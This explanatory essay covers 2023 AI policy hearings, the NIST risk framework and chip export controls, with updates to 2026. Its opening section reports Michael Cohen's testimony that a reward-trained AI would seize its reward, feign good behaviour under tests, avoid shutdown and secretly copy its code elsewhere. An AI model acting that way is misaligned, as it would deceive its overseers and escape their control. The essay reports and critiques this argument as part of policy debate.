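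Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, gave the starkest warning. He told MPs that superhuman AI, which he defined as AI that does almost any task better than people can, "could kill everyone" (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He based this on the way developers train AI systems.

They often do it with rewards, much as an owner trains a dog with treats. The dog learns to do whatever gets it treats. That means obeying while the owner controls the supply, but a dog that finds the treat cupboard can help itself. A bear in the woods, offered treats the same way, would probably take the whole bag because it is strong enough to.

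Cohen argued that a sufficiently capable AI system would be like the bear. Training would have made it choose whatever actions lead to the most reward. Once it could take over the process that delivers the reward, doing so would bring more reward than obeying. It could do this without malfunctioning, because seizing the reward "would actually be what its algorithm tells it to do". It would then use as much energy as it could to keep control, leaving none for people.

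For the same reason, he said that for anyone worried about an AI system causing a catastrophe, "running it through a bunch of tests is not going to help much". A system too weak to seize its reward does best by behaving well, so its good behaviour doesn't show what it would do with more power. A much more capable system would have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it.

Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP who co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI, objected that people could surely "just pull the plug". Cohen agreed that they could with the AI of 2023, but said that a system much smarter than people in every field would presumably avoid raising alarm while people could still shut it down. He said that in its position he might start by copying his code to a machine that nobody knew about. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic and changed the subject.

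If such abilities arrive gradually, a clumsy system will probably try to seize its reward, fail, and alert everyone before a competent one exists. But Cohen expected progress in bursts, and thought the world might still look much as it did that day just months before superhuman AI appeared. He gave superhuman AI a small chance of arriving within five years and said it might take more than 60.

Cohen proposed regulating "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world" and leaving most other AI alone. He argued that a system that only makes predictions has no plan to carry out, and that one that imitates a person should be no more likely to seize power than that person. Regulators would examine the design of the training algorithm, since nobody could reliably inspect what a finished model had learned, and they would not need to agree on a definition of AI. When Aaron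 Bell, another Conservative, doubted that every country would comply, Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars that was labelled "geopolitical dominance" but killed everyone. Cohen said no government would race to press it if they all understood what it did.

The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that a system trained with rewards will pursue the reward itself. It might instead learn habits that happened to earn rewards in training. Cohen's division between prediction and planning has also become harder to apply. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT both to predict text and to earn rewards based on human ratings, and by 2026 AI companies were using rewards to turn language models into agents that carry out long tasks. A rule on his terms might now cover many of the industry's most valuable products. That makes his concern more pressing, but the rule would also cost far more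 than he suggested to the committee.

### Michael Osborne's warning about an arms race

Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, agreed with everything Cohen had said. He did not think human-level AI was close, and said ChatGPT could not work out how to join two sheets of paper with a pair of scissors and a sticking plaster. He was more worried about how competition was already affecting companies. Google had recalled its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and was willing to "recalibrate" the risk it accepted when releasing AI tools, because of pressure from OpenAI. Computer Weekly's *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom* led with this part of the hearing.

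Osborne told MPs that Google had said so publicly, but Kahn's newsletter the day before had traced the word to internal documents obtained by the New York Times. Those documents also showed plans for more than 20 AI products that year. The mistake hardly weakens Osborne's example, since a company has less reason to exaggerate in private. However, the documents show what Google planned, not which safeguards it later dropped.

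He also meant "arms race" literally. Armies can use AI to control drones and interpret satellite images, and he saw the United States and China competing for that advantage. He wanted governments to take a precautionary approach and buy as much time as they could. He had some hope that countries could agree on rules, as they had for nuclear weapons, provided they came to see advanced AI as comparably dangerous.

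### The industry witnesses

The second panel talked mostly about AI that businesses and hospitals could already use. Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade association with about 1,000 members, said AI could add 10% to Britain's GDP by the end of 2030. Bell calculated that this meant an extra 1% of growth a year for eight years, in a country that had long struggled to grow by much more than 1.5%. Holden could not say how much growth AI had produced so far, and Clark asked her to send the committee her evidence.

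She supported the government's plan to rely on existing regulators, who knew their own industries, provided they had enough staff and worked together. She thought the EU's draft AI Act was too rigid because its list of high-risk uses would soon need updating. But she also wanted British rules to fit with European ones, since many of her members sold in both markets. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, suggested that this was a contradiction.

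Manish Patel, who ran the healthcare AI firm Jiva.ai, gave the panel's best example of a hidden failure. A program that appeared to detect breast cancer very accurately had been reading the diagnosis printed in a corner of each scan. The developers found this only when they examined which part of the image the program used. This supports Cohen's point that good test results can mislead, though here closer inspection solved the problem.

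Patel also saw a problem with rules aimed at particular techniques. He estimated that about 93% of people working in AI used some form of neural network, and said a law written for neural networks would become useless if researchers found a better method. He preferred a broad division between tools that recognise patterns and systems that approach human intelligence, with stricter rules for those systems once they left the laboratory. Cohen's division was similar, but he wanted regulators to intervene at the design stage. When Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative, asked whether the industry would have to include a way to shut down AI that can plan, Patel said, "Inherently, you probably will at some point."

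### Two congressmen use ChatGPT

American lawmakers were also starting to take an interest. Altman visited Congress in January and met senators including Mark Warner, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management. Wyden pressed him on bias in decisions about housing and jobs. Constituents who contacted one congressional office were mainly teachers worried about cheating, the problem behind the school bans. *Could ChatGPT be your child's next tutor?* (Jones, 2023) reported that Virginia Foxx, the Republican chair of the House education committee, told ABC News that schools would have to deal with cheating themselves and that she planned no hearings on ChatGPT.

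On 23 January, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, wrote in the New York Times that he was "freaked out" by unregulated AI. ChatGPT had written the article's opening paragraph, about autonomous weapons roaming the streets. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2023) highlighted his concerns about self-driving vehicles and facial recognition. Lieu called for a federal agency to regulate AI and promised a bill for a commission that would first recommend how the agency should work, according to Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not* (2023).

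Lieu asked for much less in the resolution he introduced on 26 January. He had told ChatGPT to act as him and write a resolution "generally expressing support for Congress to focus on AI". The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes the full 168-word text. The resolution would have put the House on record as supporting attention to AI, so that its development was safe and ethical and its benefits were widely shared. Even if the House had passed it, it would have created no duties for anyone. The House sent it to the science committee, where LegiScan's *US HR66* (2023) still lists it as pending.

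The same week, Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, stood on the House floor and read a one-minute speech written by ChatGPT. It announced a bill to create a joint American and Israeli centre for AI research. The bill did not regulate anyone, but Auchincloss later described the speech as "a call to action" to make policymakers more purposeful about AI. Neither his bill nor the commission bill that Lieu introduced in June 2023 became law.

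### American and British legislation in December 2026

Nearly four years later, Congress had not passed a law regulating the most advanced AI models, but members were proposing much stronger bills. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, roughly what Lieu had asked for, and let the government block the release of a dangerous model. They would also leave stronger state laws in force.

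Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, whereas Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could lead to limits on how quickly capabilities grow. Such limits would come close to Osborne's plea to play for time, though most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

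Britain kept to the approach Holden had supported. Its March 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators, and in early December 2026 the country still had no general AI statute. But the government's language had changed a great deal. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham asked other countries to agree that people must always remain in control of AI, and warned that systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and risk disclosure. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first.

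## 26 and 27 January: the US risk framework and the chipmaking equipment agreement

On 26 January, the day Lieu introduced his resolution, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The next day, American, Dutch and Japanese officials finished talks in Washington on restricting sales of chipmaking machines to China. Those restrictions would bind companies, but the three governments did not publish the agreement.

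### How NIST defined risk and trustworthy AI

NIST, a measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department, has no power to regulate AI companies. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told it to write the framework, two years before ChatGPT came out. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

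NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. A hospital chatbot that often misstates visiting hours may therefore pose less risk than one that very rarely tells a patient to take a double dose. NIST gives no formula for combining likelihood and severity.

The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

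- valid and reliable, meaning that it does its job accurately and keeps doing so;
- safe;
- secure and resilient against attacks and unexpected events;
- accountable and transparent;
- explainable and interpretable, so that people can understand how it reached a result and what the result means;
- privacy-enhanced;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, and warns that the characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when there is little data. NIST leaves each organisation to settle such conflicts and explain its choice.

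The practical part of the framework sorts 72 desirable outcomes into four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the setting and what could go wrong in it, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers decisions about the risks. Organisations can pick the outcomes that suit them, though NIST expects most to start with govern and then map.

### A hospital adopts a chatbot

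Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions after they go home, and a software firm offers one built on another company's language model. If the hospital followed the framework closely, it would do roughly the following.

Under **Govern**, the hospital makes a senior executive responsible for the decision, trains the staff involved and adds the chatbot to a list of its AI systems. Because the hospital does not control the underlying model, it also plans what to do if the model fails or the supplier has a security breach.

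**Map.** It writes down who will use the chatbot, for what, and which questions should go to a nurse. It lists the legal and technical risks of the supplier's model, estimates how likely and how harmful each kind of error would be, and decides how much risk it will accept. At this point it may conclude that a printed leaflet would be enough.

**Measure.** The hospital tests the chatbot on questions like those its patients ask, and involves assessors who did not build it in the testing. It checks whether the answers are worse for some groups of patients, and records any risks it cannot measure.

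Under **Manage**, the hospital decides whether to launch the chatbot, deals with the most serious risks first and documents those that remain. After launch it monitors the supplier's model as well as the chatbot, since an update could make earlier tests out of date. Staff need a way to switch the chatbot off, and the hospital tells affected patients about errors.

The supplier's model is the hardest part because, as NIST acknowledges, a developer may not disclose how it measured risk, or may have used measures that do not fit the customer's purpose. The hospital can ask how risk was measured, but the framework does not require the supplier to answer.

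### No set level of acceptable risk

If tests found 3 dangerous answers per 1,000, a hospital that had decided to accept 1 per 1,000 would reject the chatbot, and one that accepted 5 would launch it. Both would have followed the framework, because it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear. NIST does say that development and deployment should stop when the risk is unacceptable, such as when severe harm is already happening or a catastrophe is possible. But each organisation decides whether it has reached that point, and it faces no penalty under the framework if it carries on regardless. By contrast, companies already had to follow China's deep synthesis rules that month.

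There is a good case for this flexibility. An error rate that would be unacceptable in medical advice may be harmless in film recommendations. Hospitals already answer to health regulators who know more about medicine than NIST does. NIST also said experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk, so any numerical limit set in January 2023 would have been partly a guess.

These arguments are strongest where another authority already sets a standard. No such authority covered general-purpose chatbots in the United States, and the companies selling them had a commercial reason to set generous limits. NIST wrote that the framework alone would not provide "the appropriate incentives", and the calls for binding law that week were attempts to supply them.

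### Revisions to the framework

NIST published a companion profile for generative AI on 26 July 2024. It covers 12 risks, including invented facts, help with making weapons and leaks of personal data, and suggests actions for each under the framework's four functions. The profile is voluntary too, but a Texas law in effect since January 2026 gives it some legal force. A company that discovers its own violation of the law through an internal review has a defence if it substantially followed the profile.

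In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its risk framework. An obvious candidate for removal is a passage under "govern" that asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The effect on testing is harder to predict. The hospital's check for whether some patients get worse answers comes under fairness and bias. NIST could keep that material without the diversity passage, but might weaken it if it reads the instruction broadly.

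NIST's website still listed the revision as in progress in August 2026. On 7 April, NIST had released a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for "superintelligence", although existing legal definitions stay the same for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?* By the next day, a NIST web page dating from 2017 had been retitled *Super intelligence* but still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that other agencies were also using both terms in December.

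### The American chip rules of October 2022

NIST's parent department has much stronger powers over trade. The Commerce Department runs US export controls, rules that make selling certain goods or knowledge abroad depend on a government licence. On 7 October 2022 it imposed sweeping controls on sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making chips. The equipment rules aimed to stop Chinese companies from producing chips beyond three thresholds:

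| Type of chip | What it does | Level the rules target |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Carries out calculations | 16 nanometres (nm) or below |
| DRAM | Short-term memory | 18 nm or below |
| NAND | Long-term storage | 128 layers or more |

For logic and DRAM chips, a smaller number means a more advanced generation. NAND manufacturers stack memory cells in layers, so more layers mean more storage.

*Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, by Gregory Allen and Emily Benson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains how the rules worked. The rules listed 11 types of machine that are useful only for advanced chips. Chinese-owned companies could hardly ever get a licence for one, because officials would refuse applications by default. Many other machines can make both old and new chips, and whether a company could buy those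 depended on the factory they were for. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, could not buy them for its 14 nm plants but could for its 28 nm plants. The same restrictions applied to components and expert advice.

Nearly every Chinese chip factory used American machines, so the United States could do a lot of damage to China's chip industry by itself, at least for a while. The danger was that foreign firms would backfill, selling China the equipment that American firms no longer could. Dutch and Japanese companies had avoided some of these product lines because competing with established American firms would have cost billions for a small share of the market. With the Americans gone from China, the investment might have become profitable. Allen and Benson thought China would probably need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch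 or Japanese help. These are rough judgements, but the allies would have been worth persuading even if the difference were much smaller.

In the talks, the United States wanted to prevent backfilling and to stop China from getting advanced lithography machines. Lithography is the step in chipmaking that prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The United States could not block sales of these machines alone, because Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99% of the world market for the main machines in 2019. The Dutch company ASML leads that market, and Japan's Nikon is a smaller rival.

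### An agreement without a public text

Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the talks had concluded on 27 January. No public announcement was planned, and the restrictions could take months to carry out. Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, had said earlier that day that if anything came of the talks, it was "questionable if this will be made very visible". Allen and Benson attribute the secrecy mainly to fear of Chinese retaliation. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because the governments had not yet worked out some details.

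Bloomberg's sources said the Netherlands would block "at least some" immersion machines. Allen and Benson reached a similar answer, mostly by elimination among the five main types of lithography. The Dutch had refused since 2019 to license extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced type, for export to China. I-line machines, the oldest type, were in wide use by the mid-1980s and are not useful for making advanced chips. That left three types that use deep ultraviolet light. From most to least advanced, they are argon fluoride immersion (which puts water between the lens and the silicon to print finer patterns), argon fluoride dry, and krypton fluoride.

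Two American reports from 2021 pointed to immersion machines. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended denying China both EUV and immersion machines to limit its production at 16 nm and below, the threshold the October rules later used for logic chips. A Georgetown University research centre's report called these machines China's "top chokepoint". A Chinese company was also already marketing dry and krypton fluoride machines, though far inferior ones, so China had at least the beginnings of a substitute for those types.

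Export law showed that the agreement had to involve new Dutch restrictions. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on sensitive goods, covered a lithography machine if its light had a wavelength shorter than 193 nm or if it could print features of 45 nm or less. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nm, which escapes the first test. For the second, governments multiply the wavelength by 0.35 and divide by the lens's numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light it can focus. For a typical immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35, that gives:

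0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nm

This is too coarse for the list to apply. Russia, a member, could veto any change to the list, so the Dutch needed another legal route. Allen and Benson identified one in an EU provision that lets a member state require licences for goods that may contribute to nuclear weapons or missiles. The American rules had stressed this link to weapons, since China uses supercomputers in its weapons research.

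### The Dutch and Japanese rules

The rules that followed largely confirmed the inference, but the Dutch ones covered only some immersion machines. From 1 September 2023, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its NXT:2000i and newer immersion models outside the EU. The Dutch rules did not cover two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, so Bloomberg's "at least some" was more accurate than saying the restrictions would cover the whole technology. In October 2023, the United States used its own law to restrict the two older models for some advanced Chinese factories, and the Dutch government took over their licensing in September 2024.

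Japan's rules took effect on 23 July 2023 and included 23 types of equipment. The list covered immersion lithography but also machines for cleaning, etching and depositing material on silicon, several of which could have replaced American products. That breadth is good evidence that the ban on backfilling was part of the agreement. Neither country's rules named China.

### Evidence on the effects

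Chinese chipmakers had been buying machines as fast as they could even before October 2022, and they used the months between the January talks and the Dutch rules to stockpile more. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 49% in the first quarter of 2024. Stockpiling doesn't explain all of the rise, since ASML was also filling old orders and many of the machines were for ordinary chips.

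In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm chip made by SMIC, well beyond the 16 nm threshold. SMIC could make the chip without an EUV machine by exposing each layer several times on immersion machines it already had, which takes longer and usually ruins more chips. The phone shows that the controls came too late to stop China from crossing the threshold, but not that they pushed SMIC forward, because SMIC had shown that it could make simple 7 nm chips before the controls began. Without EUV, Chinese firms have found it harder to go further, while Taiwan's TSMC moved on to 3 nm and then 2 nm.

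The gap between Chinese and American AI models is weaker evidence about the January agreement. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed its first comparable model, and many people concluded that export controls had failed. But DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to stay within the October 2022 limits and could legally sell in China until October 2023. The controls on lithography machines could not have kept DeepSeek from getting those chips, because they limit the chips China makes for itself. DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money.

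Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, predicted two days before the agreement that China would develop the technology itself. "That will take time, but ultimately they will get there," he said. Roger Dassen, the company's finance chief, similarly said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML has an interest in this argument, since China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025, but the argument could still be right. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate the right light but had not yet produced a working chip.

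China was already trying to make its chip industry self-sufficient before 2022, so the controls did not create that ambition. They probably did give Chinese factories a stronger reason to buy local machines and tolerate their faults. The agreement seems to have slowed China's most advanced production, but also to have helped its equipment makers. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how long the delay lasts, and a Chinese EUV machine that worked reliably in a factory would largely end it.

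### The dispute over the MATCH Act

By late 2026 the allies were arguing in public about how much further to tighten export controls. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in April, would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines itself. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk.

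The bill would cover more of the deep ultraviolet machines and tighten the rules on servicing those already in China. The servicing rules may matter more than the ban on new sales, because export bans don't affect the machines that Chinese firms stockpiled in 2023, while servicing rules can limit the spare parts and skilled maintenance those complex machines need. The 2021 commission had already viewed China's inability to repair or replace equipment as a way to limit its production.

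The Dutch government objects above all to another country deciding what Dutch companies may export. People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with its own reasons to publicise the dispute, reported in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) that Rob Jetten, the prime minister, called the bill "extremely unwise" and that the EU's trade commissioner also raised serious concerns. Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress that tighter curbs could undermine the technological lead they are meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Jetten announced his own appeal to Congress in early December, The Hague Insider reported in *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

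In January 2023 the Biden administration won the Netherlands' cooperation partly by letting the Dutch government write its own rules and say little about them. The MATCH Act would replace that arrangement with a public deadline. The deadline might close gaps faster, but American controls still depend on Dutch officials to license and police ASML's exports.
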